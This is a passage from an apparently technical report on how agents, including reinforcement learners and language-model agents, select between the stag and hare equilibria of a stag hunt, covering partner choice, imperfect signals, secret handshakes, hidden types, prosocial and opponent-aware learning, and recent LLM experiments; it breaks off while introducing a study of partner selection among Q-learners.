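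When p is above 0.75, everyone lives in the same location and plays stag there. Play in global meetings depends on the share of fine reasoners. If they make up 30% of the population, they can't sustain hare among themselves, because 70% of the agents they meet globally play stag anyway, so everyone plays stag everywhere. If fine reasoners make up 90%, they can sustain it. Out of 100 agents, 40 errors would switch the fine reasoners from stag to hare in global meetings, but switching them back would take 50, because only the ten coarse reasoners play stag there. Bilancini and colleagues prove that stag wins in global meetings if fine reasoners are fewer than 40% of the population, and that fine reasoners play hare there if they are more than 80%.

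More fine reasoning can therefore help or hurt. At p = 0.3, raising the share of fine reasoners from 30% to 90% increases the use of stag from 9% to 27% of all play, because more agents use it locally. At p = 0.8, the same change reduces it from 100% to 82%. (The abstract of the paper describes the effect the other way round, with fine reasoning helping when interaction is mostly local. The theorems and the simulations support the version given here.)

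The theorems leave gaps for intermediate values, so Bilancini and colleagues simulated 100 agents in three locations. The two types stayed in separate locations for values of p up to 0.6. Above that, the whole population played stag if fewer than half of the agents were fine reasoners. If more than half were, the fine reasoners played hare in every location. Each run lasted 100,000 periods with an error rate of 10%, so the results don't depend on errors becoming vanishingly rare.

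The model fixes each agent's type in advance. If telling the two kinds of meeting apart took effort, agents would have no reason to do it once everyone played stag everywhere. In the other two outcomes, it would still be worth the effort for agents who find it easy.

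## Choosing partners whose behaviour cannot be seen in advance

Most results on partner choice assume that an agent knows what a prospective partner will do. Staudigl and Weidenholzer's agents know which action every other agent played last period, and Ely's agents know how the agents at each location play. With this information, anyone who wanted a stag partner could find one, which is why eight stag players could convert a hundred agents with ten partners each.

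An AI agent usually knows less. It may have read another agent's self-description, but that description may be out of date, wrong or copied from someone else. A later section covers how language models react to these descriptions.

### How accurate a signal has to be

Suppose every agent has a signal, such as a line on its card naming its protocol, that is right with probability q. A stag player then looks like a stag player with probability q, and a hare player looks like a stag player with probability 1 − q. As in the one-sided link models, agents pick their partners and get a payoff only from those they pick. Stag players pick only agents that look like stag players, and hare players pick anyone.

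If the share of stag players is x, the share of real stag players among those a stag player picks is

s = qx / [qx + (1 − q)(1 − x)].

Stag pays 1 + 4s per partner and hare pays 4 − x, so stag is better when

q / (1 − q) > (1 − x)(3 − x) / [x(1 + x)].

The last column of the table is for a signal that is right about everyone except hare players who deliberately copy it.

| Share of stag players | Accuracy needed for stag to pay | Share of hare players who can copy a perfect signal before stag stops paying |
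| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 50% | 100% |
| 50% | 62.5% | 60% |
| 30% | 82.9% | 21% |
| 10% | 96.0% | 4.2% |
| 1% | 99.7% | 0.3% |

A signal that is right half the time carries no information, so the first row gives the same 60% threshold as random matching. Further down the table, stag players are rarer and need more accurate signals because hare players misread as stag players can outnumber the real ones, as with the imperfect labels earlier. Partner choice therefore helps stag least when stag is rare and needs the most help.

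Checking more than one signal helps a lot if their errors are independent. When 10% of agents play stag, one signal that is right 90% of the time is not enough, but two are, because a stag player is 81 times as likely as another agent to pass both checks. However, an agent that can copy one signal may also be able to copy the other, in which case the second check adds nothing.

In the running game, a hare player has no reason to copy a stag player's signal unless it has spare time and would otherwise earn nothing. This is also why an announcement of stag is believable. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defector does have a reason to copy cooperators' signals, because it always wants to meet cooperators. *The Algebra of Assortativity and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Bergstrom, 2001) discusses voluntary matching with informative but imperfect signals in the prisoner's dilemma, and results from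 that game may be too pessimistic about signals in a stag hunt.

### The secret handshake

In 1990, Arthur Robson described how a few agents could escape an inefficient convention by using a signal that nobody else uses. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) summarises the argument. These agents, called mutants, play the conventional action against the incumbents and the efficient action against one another.

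Suppose everyone in the running game plays hare, and then a few agents start opening each conversation with an offer to use the compact protocol. These agents play stag if their partner makes the same offer and hare otherwise. They earn 5 from each other and 4 from ordinary hare players, who also earn 4 from each other. They never do worse than hare players and do better once there are at least two of them, so this handshake can spread even if partners are assigned at random. The agents don't need to refuse anyone, because they can adjust their action to the partner they get.

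Karl Wärneryd (1991) and Karl Schlag (1993) pointed out that the incumbents may already use every available message at random, which leaves no unused message to serve as the handshake. *Observations on Cooperation* (2020) notes that if messages are free and finite in number, any perfect equilibrium of the game without messages can survive in this way.

The incumbents may also respond to an unfamiliar message in a way that hurts the sender. In the running game, they could respond by playing stag with probability 0.6. The sender's expected payoff is then 3.4 whichever action it chooses, which is less than the 4 that incumbents earn from each other. This response barely lowers the incumbents' average payoff while such messages are rare.

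There are two main replies. Kim and Sobel (1995) use stochastic stability arguments, for which drift gives an intuition. If messages don't affect what anyone does, agents lose nothing by changing which ones they send, so a message may eventually fall out of use and become available for a handshake. Wärneryd (1998) adds a penalty for complexity. If complicated strategies carry a slightly larger penalty than simple ones, agents have a reason to drop elaborate habits of sending and answering messages that bring them nothing.

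In games where agents' preferences are private, *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values* (2020) treats resistance to secret-handshake mutants as necessary for a convention to be evolutionarily stable.

A different objection is that others can copy the handshake once it is established. *Observations on Cooperation* adapts an argument by Wiseman and Yilankaya (2001), in which using the handshake slightly lowers an agent's payoff and the underlying game rewards defection. Agents that use the handshake to cooperate spread through a population of defectors. Then "defective handshakers" arrive, who use the handshake but defect. Finally, agents that defect without using the handshake take over, returning the population to its original state.

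This cycle does not carry over to the running game, because an impostor would get 4 from handshake users instead of 3 if it dropped the signal. Impostors can still do damage if there are enough of them, because the agents that send the signal play the original stag hunt among themselves. If fewer than 60% of the agents that send the signal play stag, stag is no longer the best response to it.

One way to rule out impostors is to assume they can't produce the signal. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) describes the "green beard" effect, an idea due to Hamilton and Dawkins. A gene gives its carriers a green beard and makes them altruistic towards others who have one, and people without the gene can't grow the beard. Biologists disagree about how far this happens in nature. A line of text on an agent's card doesn't satisfy the assumption, because any agent can write the same line.

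### Visible actions and hidden types

An agent may need to know more about a partner than its action. For example, two agents may both use the compact protocol but store their data in formats that are hard to convert. Bilancini and Boncinelli (2015), in *Social Coordination with Locally Observable Types*, add a second characteristic, type, to Staudigl and Weidenholzer's partner-limit model. Each agent belongs to one of two types and incurs a penalty for each partner of the other type. Agents can see what everyone plays and know how many agents of each type play each action, but they learn another agent's type only after linking to it.

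For example, suppose that 100 agents play the running game, 50 of each type, with three partners each and negligible linking costs. If the penalty is below 1, everyone playing stag is the only stochastically stable convention, because even a stag partner of the wrong type is then worth more than 4, the most that a hare player can earn from a partner. Three errors are enough to reach all stag, and at least 97 are needed to leave it. Hidden types therefore don't affect which convention is selected, but they do affect the network, because agents that find a partner of their own type keep that partner, and the two types end up separate.

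If the penalty is above 9.9, then in the long run all agents of one type play stag and all agents of the other type play hare. Either type can end up with the better convention.

Everyone playing stag doesn't last. Suppose the penalty is 10, everyone plays stag and all links are between agents of the same type. An agent of type x then loses its partners by mistake. Of the 99 stag players it could link to, 50 are of type y, so a new link earns it 5 from the game but brings an expected penalty of 5.05. The agent is better off alone, and since it then earns nothing with either action, it may play hare.

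If a second agent of type x makes the same mistake, it can link to the first one without risk, because it knows that the only hare player is of type x. It earns 4 by playing hare with that partner, which is better than gambling on a stag player. The group can grow one error at a time until everyone of type x plays hare.

Once types and actions match perfectly, an agent that makes a mistake can safely return to its old action, because everyone who plays that action is of its own type. In this example, leaving such a state takes three errors. If one of a hare player's partners switches to stag, the hare player can replace that partner with another hare player of its own type, so it has a reason to switch to stag only if all three partners do. The action has become a reliable signal of type, although no one chose it for that purpose. No one incurs the penalty in this state, but half of the agents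 earn 4 per partner when they could earn 5.

Bilancini and Boncinelli argue that this split between types doesn't depend on a conflict between payoff dominance and risk dominance. The types would still split if stag were the better choice by both criteria, as long as an agent needed at least two stag partners before it wanted to switch. The journal version of *Social coordination with locally observable types* gives a counterexample for agents with only one partner each. If the hare players are linked in a circle, each to the next, one error can spread stag to all of them.

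The split also depends on agents losing track of their old partners. An agent that could find them again could return without risk, and one mistake would no longer leave it stranded. The argument holds as long as there is some chance that an agent can't trace its old partners, but an AI agent that keeps a log of addresses might avoid the problem altogether. For penalties between 1 and 9.9, the two main results don't determine the long-run outcome.

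### Paying to learn what a partner prefers

In the running game, all agents agree that stag is better if everyone plays it. When agents disagree about which convention is better, knowing about their partners matters even if they can't choose those partners. Rozzi (2021), in *Competing Conventions with Costly Information Acquisition*, studies two groups that meet at random and prefer different conventions. Before each meeting, an agent can pay to learn its partner's group, which lets it choose a different action for each group. Otherwise, it must use the same action with everyone.

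Suppose 60 agents come from vendor A and 40 from vendor B. A's agents get 6 when they coordinate on protocol a and 4 when they coordinate on b. B's agents get 2 from a and 8 from b. If two agents use different protocols, both get nothing.

When learning is free or almost free, agents use their favourite protocol within their own group. In meetings between groups, everyone uses b in the long run. If these meetings use b, 40% of B's agents, or 16, must switch to a by mistake before A's agents prefer a. If the meetings use a, only 20% of A's agents, or 12, must switch to b by mistake before B's agents prefer b. The minority gets its way because its preference is stronger. If both groups' preferences were equally strong, the majority would get its way.

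Only A's agents ever need to pay for information in this example. B's agents use b with everyone, so they don't need to know whom they are dealing with.

If learning a partner's group takes too much off an agent's payoff, no agent does it and all of them use b. Even two of A's agents then use b with each other, and get 4 instead of the 6 they could have had. Stronger preferences on both sides can lead to a worse result. If each group got 9 from its favourite protocol and 1 from the other, every agent would use its favourite with everyone, and every meeting between the groups would fail. This does not happen when the deduction for learning is small, because agents that know whom they are meeting can adapt.

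For the first set of payoffs, Rozzi's results cover costs below about 0.02 and above about 3.15 per meeting. Between those values, he expects agents to keep learning at lower costs and to stop at higher ones, but he leaves the exact outcome open. An accurate public card stating an agent's vendor could reduce the cost of learning to almost zero.

### Preferences for one's own kind

Agents' own preferences might also lead them to good partners, even if they can't see what others want. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2026) studies this in a newer version of the model mentioned earlier, in which preferences guide agents' choices but material payoffs determine which preferences spread.

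The model covers only stable outcomes and leaves out the search for partners. An outcome is stable if each pair plays an equilibrium given their preferences, and no two agents can both gain by leaving their partners and agreeing on another equilibrium with each other. Partners can use a shared random signal, such as a coin toss, to decide who does what.

If agents can see each other's preferences, self-interest is enough for them to reach stag in the running game. Two agents who play hare with their current partners can leave them, agree on stag and get 5 each, and neither has a reason to break the agreement. Wang and Wu prove that self-interested agents do at least as well as any competitor whenever the outcome with the highest joint payoff is an equilibrium of this kind.

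Self-interest fails in some games. In one example, an agent always gains by taking. Two takers get 3 each, but if one agent takes and the other yields, the taker gets 8 and the other gets 2. Self-interested agents all take and earn 3. Agents that care about the pair's total could take turns and average 5. But if they care about the total with every partner, they will also accept 2 from someone who keeps the 8, so others can exploit them.

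Agents with what Wang and Wu call parochial efficient preferences avoid both problems. They value the pair's total payoff if the partner has the same preferences, and value nothing if it doesn't. They therefore pair up with each other and earn the highest possible joint payoff. Even if they split it unequally, both shares go to agents of this type, so the type averages half of that payoff per agent. No other type can average more, because no pair can earn a higher joint payoff.

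A second type, which Wang and Wu call "morally constrained selfish", cares about its own payoff, but only when the pair's total is as high as possible. It also does at least as well as any competitor when preferences are visible.

Hidden preferences make it harder to leave a bad partner. Agents now see only a label, which may cover several types, and an agent that proposes a new match can't be sure who will accept. Wang and Wu count a proposal as viable only if it is worthwhile no matter how agents of other types respond.

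Suppose everyone in the running game plays hare and has the same label, and a share q of the agents are self-interested. The rest may accept any proposal and play hare anyway, so a self-interested agent that proposes stag can count on a payoff of only 5q + (1 − q). This exceeds its current payoff of 4 only if q is above 75%. The threshold is higher than the usual 60% because the agent already has a partner who reliably plays hare.

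Now suppose that the share q has parochial efficient preferences instead. Such an agent values its current match at 8q, because it gets a total of 8 with a partner of its own kind and cares about no one else. If it proposes stag, it can expect at least 10q, so it prefers to leave however small q is. A partner of another type can't make it worse off by its own preferences. Wang and Wu prove that parochial efficient agents do at least as well as any competing type in every game they consider, even when preferences are hidden.

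The morally constrained selfish type loses this guarantee. It can do worse than a competitor when the best way to play is unique, apart from swapping roles, and gives one partner more than the other. An agent in the worse role may stay there because a new partner could be of another type and leave it with even less. The running example does not meet this condition, because two stag players earn the same.

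Dekel and colleagues (2007), cited by Wang and Wu, found that self-interested behaviour is favoured when partners are assigned at random and nobody can observe preferences. Parochial efficient agents avoid this outcome because they can keep looking for one another.

But the model leaves out what these agents lose while they search. If only 20% of agents are parochial efficient, one that proposes stag to a random partner can expect as little as 1.8 in material payoff, while hare players earn 4. The agent doesn't mind the lower payoff, but it would make the agent's preferences less likely to spread. Wang and Wu suggest informally that each new match could reveal more about the agents involved and make labels more precise. Finding out whether this happens before the losses drive such agents out would require a dynamic model, which they leave to future work.

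## Which equilibrium AI agents reach with assigned partners

To tell what partner choice adds, we need to know how AI agents behave when their partners are assigned. Researchers have tested two kinds of agent. Reinforcement learners start by acting more or less at random and adjust their behaviour over many rounds according to their rewards. Language-model agents choose an action after reading the rules and a record of earlier rounds in their prompt, and they usually learn nothing permanent from the game.

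### Learners that treat their partner as part of the environment

The simplest way to train several reinforcement learners is to let each one treat the others as part of its environment. Each agent then looks for the behaviour that earns it the most reward, as if its partner's behaviour were fixed.

If an agent in the running game plays stag with probability p and its partner plays stag with probability q, the agent's expected payoff is p(1 + 4q) + (1 − p)(4 − q), which changes with p at a rate of 5q − 3. An agent that learns by policy gradient adjusts its probabilities in whatever direction raises its expected reward, so it moves towards stag only when q is above 0.6.

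When two agents each hunt stag with probability 0.5, each can raise its expected payoff by hunting stag slightly less often. Once both probabilities have dropped to 0.4, the incentive to lower them further has doubled. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) describes this drift in games where the payoff for hunting stag alone is low enough. A slight doubt about the partner makes the safe action better, and each agent's caution then gives the other more reason for doubt.

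The starting point still matters. If both agents start above 0.6 they end at stag, and if both start below it they end at hare. When one is above and the other below, the outcome depends on who crosses the threshold first. The exact boundary depends on the version of policy gradient. In one version, the natural policy gradient, p changes at a rate proportional to p(1 − p)(5q − 3), so learning slows as p approaches 0 or 1. For two agents that learn this way at the same speed, the boundary is the curve on which

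p³(1 − p)² = q³(1 − q)², with p and q on opposite sides of 0.6.

Just over 35% of all starting points lie on the stag side. This set of starting points is stag's basin of attraction.

Risk dominance affects these learners differently from the noisy learners of the earlier models. A large population that never stops making errors spends nearly all its time at hare. With two gradient learners, risk dominance gives hare the larger basin, but a pair that reaches stag can stay there because their policies become less and less random and training eventually ends.

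### Making one learner care about its partner

Peysakhovich and Lerer change what an agent learns to maximise. Their prosocial agent gives weight α to its partner's reward and 1 − α to its own. With α = 0.5, its threshold for stag in the running game is 0.4, as we saw earlier.

For the natural-gradient learners above, this gives the following basins.

| Agents with α = 0.5 | Their thresholds for stag | Starting points that lead to stag |
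| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.6 and 0.6 | 35.5% |
| One | 0.4 and 0.6 | 50% |
| Both | 0.4 and 0.4 | 64.5% |

Making one agent prosocial gives the pair half of the total improvement. That agent also benefits, since it earns 5 rather than 4 whenever its influence leads the pair to choose stag. A company that controls only one agent and cares only about that agent's earnings could therefore have a reason to make it prosocial.

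Peysakhovich and Lerer prove a stronger result for what they call generalised stag hunts. Making either player more prosocial enlarges the basin of joint hunting, and if α is high enough for one player, joint hunting becomes the only outcome that learning can reach from a mixed start. Their definition requires the safe action to do at least as well against a hunter as against another safe player. The running game doesn't satisfy it, because hare earns 3 against stag and 4 against hare. Prosociality can shrink hare's basin in the running game but can't eliminate it, because even an agent with α = 1, which cares only about its partner, prefers hare when its partner plays stag less than 20% of the time.

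Their first experiments used a game in which the payoff is 2 for hunting together, 1 for foraging and g for hunting alone, and they varied g. Hunting is the better choice when the partner hunts with probability above (1 − g) / (2 − g). This threshold is 0.5 at g = 0 and 0.75 at g = −2, so foraging is risk-dominant whenever g is negative. Selfish learners did poorly. Making one of the two agents prosocial helped almost as much as making both so, although neither change guaranteed success.

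With five agents, the result depended on which agents played each other. On a star network, making the central agent prosocial could greatly improve the outcome, because the other four respond only to that agent. When everyone played with everyone else, even several prosocial agents sometimes made no difference. The same was true of a "weak-link" game, in which effort lowers an agent's own payoff and the return depends on the lowest effort any agent makes, so one generous agent can't raise the minimum by itself.

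Peysakhovich and Lerer also report that prosociality helped in grid games and an Atari game, where agents had to learn long sequences of moves. But a prosocial agent needs to know its partner's rewards, and companies whose agents meet in a market may not want to share them.

Changing what agents maximise can also make stag less likely. *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) pairs agents that maximise average reward with agents that represent people according to prospect theory. The latter judge outcomes against a reference point, weigh losses more heavily than gains, and overweight small probabilities. With the typical parameter values that the paper lists and a reference point of 3, the lowest payoff from hare, a prospect-theory agent would prefer stag only if its partner played stag more than about 84% of the time. An agent that faithfully represents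 a loss-averse user may therefore be harder to coordinate with.

### Learners that anticipate each other's learning

An agent can also take into account that its partner is learning. In the running game, the partner's incentive to move towards stag is 5p − 3, so the agent strengthens that incentive by raising p. If the partner does move towards stag, the agent's own payoff changes at a rate of 5p − 1. For an agent that looks one step ahead and expects its partner to take steps of size η, these effects add

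5η(5p − 1)

to its own incentive to play stag. At p = 0.5 and η = 0.1, the addition is 0.75. The agent now moves towards stag whenever q is above 0.45, so two undecided agents would head for stag instead of hare.

The addition becomes negative when p is below 0.2. An agent that mostly plays hare earns more when its partner plays hare than when its partner plays stag, so anticipating its partner's learning gives it another reason to play hare. This anticipation can therefore push agents towards either equilibrium.

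Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, study a method that looks several steps ahead, called Meta-MAPG. They show that its update has three parts, apart from sampling noise and the error from looking only finitely far ahead:

update = ordinary policy gradient + λ × (own-learning correction + peer-learning correction).

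The own-learning correction accounts for how an agent's current behaviour affects its own later learning, and the peer-learning correction accounts for how that behaviour affects the others' learning. λ sets the strength of both. At an equilibrium, an agent has no incentive to change and the own-learning correction is zero, but the peer-learning correction generally isn't, because the agent may still gain by influencing what others learn. Shcherbinin and colleagues therefore expect only the peer-learning correction to change which equilibrium agents reach.

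Let J be the matrix that describes how the correction changes as the agents' behaviour moves away from the desired equilibrium, and let μ_M be minus the largest eigenvalue of J's symmetric part. Their condition for the correction to help is that μ_M is positive, which means the correction strengthens the pull towards the equilibrium from every direction nearby. Ordinary learning is guaranteed to approach the equilibrium if it starts within a distance of about μ/(2L), where μ is the strength of its own pull and L is an upper bound on how quickly that pull changes from place to place. The correction increases this distance to about (μ + λμ_M)/(2L).

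The result is local. It makes reaching the better equilibrium more likely only if agents have some chance of starting in the added area or drifting into it. It also doesn't establish when μ_M will be positive.

If the correction is left on permanently, the agents can settle slightly away from the equilibrium of the original game. Shcherbinin and colleagues therefore propose using it during a warm-up and then reducing it to zero. If the agents are close enough to the desired equilibrium by then, ordinary learning brings them to it.

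In their stag hunt, ordinary policy gradient reached mutual cooperation from 27.0% of 441 starting points, and Meta-MAPG from 42.6%. Hare was probably risk-dominant. They don't give the payoffs, but two agents that learn in the same way should reach stag from fewer than half of the starting points only if stag's threshold is above one half. A separate comparison, with 100 runs of each version, isolated the effect of the corrections.

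| Version | Success in the stag hunt | Success in the repeated prisoner's dilemma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary policy gradient | 27% | 8% |
| Own-learning correction only | 27% | 8% |
| Peer-learning correction only | 42% | 32% |
| Both corrections | 42% | 37% |

The confidence intervals for 27% and 42% overlap slightly. The grid of starting points is more convincing, because Meta-MAPG turned 72 failures into successes and no successes into failures. Ordinary learners succeeded from only 27.2% of starting points even when they took steps as large as Meta-MAPG's, so larger steps don't explain the improvement. Raising λ from 0 to 5 increased the share of successful starting points from 29.8% to 62.8%. Shcherbinin and colleagues didn't measure μ_M, but they checked the first correction at each starting point, and it usually pointed towards stag.

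The method has not yet shown a clear benefit with neural networks. In a variant of the video game Overcooked, two cooks stand on opposite sides of a counter, and neither can make soup alone. The median score was zero for every version tested. Using only the peer-learning correction gave the highest average, 4.77 against 3.10 for ordinary learning, but one of its 25 runs scored 117 and accounts for nearly all of that average. The version that switched the corrections off after a fixed warm-up produced no successful pair in 25 runs.

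### Stag hunts with language models

Language models don't have to learn by trial and error that hunting stag together has a higher payoff, since they can read it in the prompt. Hare must be risk-dominant for an experiment to test whether they choose stag despite the risk, and in two of three recent studies it wasn't.

*NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025) gave agents different personalities and had them play in pairs and on networks. *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates* (Justus and Baber, 2025) asked single models to choose a target on a small grid. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) had ten agents hunt together, and the hunt succeeded only if all ten chose stag.

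| Study | Successful stag | Failed stag | Hare | Stag pays if others play it with probability above | Risk-dominant action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qiu | 5 | 0 | 3 against stag, 1 against hare | 33% | Stag |
| Justus and Baber | 5 | 0 | 1 | 20% | Stag |
| Ilami and Heydari | 20 | 0 | 12 | 94.5% for each of nine others | Hare |

The last threshold is so high because stag is the better choice only if the chance that all nine others choose it exceeds 12/20, or 60%. If they choose independently, each must play stag with a probability above the ninth root of 0.6, or about 0.945. If each of the nine played stag only half the time, the average payoff would be 0.04 for stag and 12 for hare.

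Qiu used LLaMA-3.2-3B, a small model, and prompted each agent with one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. In pairs, agents played stag 52.7% of the time. Stag is the better choice whenever a partner plays it more than a third of the time, so agents that usually best-responded to this average would have played it far more often. Their choices instead depended heavily on personality. "Feeling" types played stag more than "thinking" types and earned higher payoffs.

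Qiu also placed 50 agents on networks for 20 rounds. On a regular network, where every agent had four partners, both agents played stag on 59.3% of links. Replacing many of these links with random ones reduced the figure to 51.8%. The payoffs imply that individual agents played stag about 76% of the time on the regular network and 70% after the rewiring. Qiu speculates that the regular network did better because agents' partners were often partners of each other, which protects clusters of cooperators. But by Qiu's measurements, partners were linked to each other less often on the regular network than on the rewired networks, so something else must explain the difference.

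In Justus and Baber's main comparison, the models read prompts giving each hunter's distance from the stag and from the nearest hare, then named a target without a second agent to coordinate with. Llama 3.1 70B chose stag about half the time and Mixtral 8x22B a little over a third of the time. Both agreed with expert judges much more often than 30 human participants did. These results mainly show that the models could judge whether a joint hunt was practical from a given position.

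Their second experiment shows that adding one sentence to the prompt can change the model's choice. In their example, the blue hunter is two steps from a hare and five from the stag, while its partner is one step from the stag. The model chose the stag at first, but chose the hare after the experimenters added "You are risk averse".

### Ten agents that must all choose stag

Only Ilami and Heydari tested the conflict between the two criteria. Their agents were copies of qwen2.5:7b, another small model. The agents couldn't exchange messages, but after every round they learned whether the hunt had succeeded and how many agents had chosen hare. The experimenters also varied the number of one-way links, from 0 to 90, that each let one agent see what another had done.

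Short-sighted best-responders would do very badly in this game. One error is enough to make them all abandon stag, because a single hare player ruins the hunt, but it takes nine errors to move them all from hare to stag. In the long run, they would therefore spend nearly all their time playing hare.

The language models mostly played stag. Ilami and Heydari measured each group's total payoff over 20 rounds, giving later rounds less weight. A group would score 2,566 if every agent always played stag and 1,540 if every agent always played hare. Groups without observation links averaged 2,082, and groups in which everyone could observe everyone else averaged 2,408. With 40 links, the averages ranged from 2,428 to 2,536, depending on how the links were arranged. To score 2,536, a group must succeed in at least 97% of rounds, weighted the same way.

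More observation didn't reliably improve results. The average was higher with full observation than with none, but individual runs ranked slightly higher without it, which suggests that a few very bad runs pulled down the average without observation. When agents received most of their 25 links' worth of information late in the game, they averaged 1,247, worse than if everyone had always played hare, because they kept joining hunts that failed. The difference between this condition and spreading the same information evenly wasn't statistically significant, with only 12 runs per condition.

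So risk dominance alone does not predict what these agents do over 20 rounds, but the prompt helped them considerably by stating that when the group coordinates on stag, "everyone earns far more than by hunting Hare". Ilami and Heydari also report requiring all ten agents to hunt because the model coordinated trivially under every easier rule they considered. Repeating the experiment without the statement about earnings would show how much of this success came from the payoffs.

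Being copies may also have helped the agents. The 94.5% threshold applies if the other nine choose independently. If all nine were certain to make the same choice, an agent would need to be only 60% confident that this choice was stag. For copies of one model with nearly identical prompts, the threshold is probably somewhere in between.

### Conventions on fixed networks

Assigned partners can differ from agent to agent. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) showed that language-model agents can develop shared conventions when any agent can be paired with any other. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) examine what happens when each agent instead has only a few fixed partners.

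The experiment used 16 agents, all running Gemini 2.0 Flash, on eight networks in which each agent had three neighbours. In every round, two neighbours each named one of ten letters. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents could remember their last two, five or ten interactions, and each run lasted 1,600 rounds.

Agents get the same payoff whichever letter they agree on, so no convention is payoff-dominant or risk-dominant. The experiment can therefore test whether a population settles on one convention, but not whether it would choose stag over hare in a stag hunt.

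Mehdizadeh and Hilbert call four of their networks decentralised, with short paths between agents and little clustering. The other four are more centralised or more clustered. The table gives the share of meetings that succeeded at the end of the runs and how long the number of conventions took to settle.

| Memory | Success, decentralised | Success, centralised | Rounds to settle, decentralised | Rounds to settle, centralised |
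| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 interactions | 99.6% | 94.2% | 419 | 926 |
| 10 interactions | 85.2% | 89.1% | 615 | 190 |

Longer memory made centralised networks settle faster, but often on several conventions. Neighbours agreed, but different parts of the network used different letters. Agents that connected these parts did worst because they kept meeting partners with incompatible conventions. Longer memory made this harder to overcome, since the agents also remembered more of the conflicting choices.

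Stag and hare could also coexist in the running game on such a network. An agent that responds to its three neighbours' last moves does best to copy the majority, because the 60% threshold for stag requires two of the three. A group can therefore keep playing stag if each member has two neighbours who play stag. With uniform errors, neither convention has a long-run advantage any longer, but hare still has one under logit choice, as it does on every fixed network.

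### How closely these agents resemble the noisy learners

The agents in the naming experiment come closest to the theory. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert compared their choices with two standard learning rules. In fictitious play, an agent uses recent experience to estimate what its partner will do and responds to that estimate. In the reinforcement rule, it favours whatever has earned it the most. Fictitious play, with logit choice to allow for noise, fit the choices better for all three memory lengths. That combination is close to Young's model, in which agents respond to a sample of recent plays, with logit errors added.

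However, the prompt asked the models to analyse their history and decide which letter was most likely to succeed, which nearly describes fictitious play. The good fit shows that the models can follow such an instruction, and it may not hold for an agent given only a general goal. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini made the same choice as Gemini in about 95% of 240 sampled situations, but they received the same instruction.

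If agents responded this way in the running game, the length of their memory would affect how easily they could leave a convention. An agent that remembered two interactions would prefer stag only if both partners had played stag, so one partner who played hare would be enough to make it prefer hare. With a memory of ten interactions, the number of plays sampled in Young's model, both conventions would last longer, but hare would still be easier to reach.

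Ilami and Heydari's agents also responded to one another. In the stag hunt, they moved strongly towards the actions of the agents they could observe and hardly at all towards those of the others. They may have been forming beliefs about the next round, or just copying. In that game, an agent that best-responds should choose hare if it expects even one other agent to do so, whereas an agent that copies the majority would keep choosing stag as long as most others did.

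Qiu's agents seem to have relied less on their own experience. In the prisoner's dilemma, removing the history of play left the cooperation rate at about 49%, while removing the personalities, including the partner's, reduced it to 7.4%. On networks, cooperation fell to about half its previous rate, or slightly above half, when the prompt no longer told agents how their neighbours were behaving. These results suggest that a small model can depend more on its assigned personality and on reports about its neighbours than on a particular partner's past behaviour. Qiu didn't repeat the tests in the stag hunt.

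Language models also differ from the theory's agents, which know only payoffs and past play, in that they may have read many discussions of the stag hunt. Ilami and Heydari named the game in their prompts, as did Justus and Baber. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert used arbitrary letters instead, and found no clear preference among them in 2,000 prompts without any history. An experiment that gave stag and hare equally neutral names, with hare risk-dominant, would better test whether the payoffs themselves lead agents to stag.

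AI agents' errors may also differ from those in the theoretical models. The models assume that agents err independently, so 60 of 101 agents are very unlikely to try stag at the same time. But a misleading sentence in a shared prompt could change the choices of all the copies of an AI model in one round, and error counting would count this as 60 separate errors.

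## What AI agents do when they can choose partners

The agents in the previous section could not leave a partner who played hare or defected. Most experiments that give AI agents this option use a prisoner's dilemma instead of a stag hunt. Defecting gives a higher payoff in any single round of a prisoner's dilemma, so partner choice has to remove the gain from exploiting others. In this report's stag hunt, nobody gains by exploiting a stag player, so partner choice only has to make stag players confident enough that they will meet each other.

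### Learning to leave defectors

Out-for-Tat is the rule of staying with a partner who cooperated and leaving one who defected. Researchers had already shown that cooperation can survive in a prisoner's dilemma if agents have to follow this rule. In *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Leung and Turrini (2024) tested whether agents would learn it by themselves.

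The 20 agents played a prisoner's dilemma in episodes of 20 rounds. Two cooperators got 3 each, and two defectors got 1 each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector got 5 and the cooperator got 0. Before each round, an agent saw its partner's last action and decided whether to stay. If either agent left, both went into a pool, where the program paired agents at random. So an agent could reject its current partner but couldn't pick the next one.

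The agents used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning. An agent estimates the reward that will follow from each choice in a given situation, and it usually takes the choice with the higher estimate. These agents' choice probabilities followed the same exponential formula as logit choice.

During the first 500 episodes, the agents learned to defect. Cooperation spread only after Out-for-Tat and a rule of always staying became common. Nearly 80% of agents cooperated after 100,000 episodes and about 85% after 200,000. In a comparison with random partners every round, defection quickly took over. When Leung and Turrini imposed Out-for-Tat from the start, cooperation grew faster but ended at a similar level, above 80%.

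Out-for-Tat alone doesn't stop exploitation in this game. If everyone else always cooperated with a new partner, a lone defector could earn 5 in every round, no matter how often its partners left. Tit-for-tat prevents this because a new partner sees the defector's last action and defects in return. By the end, most agents used either tit-for-tat or unconditional cooperation.

These results may depend on how the agents explore. Leung and Turrini's agents made fewer random choices as the differences between their estimates grew, which helped cooperative pairs last. Leung and Turrini note that agents that keep experimenting at a fixed rate might not form such stable pairs, but left testing this for later work.

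### Partners with no known history

Tit-for-tat worked against strangers because agents could see what a new partner had done to its previous partner. *Defection at First Sight* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) removed this information. Its 20 Q-learners played the same prisoner's dilemma, but knew nothing about a new partner until they had played one round with it. They could learn one policy for this first round and another for all later rounds.

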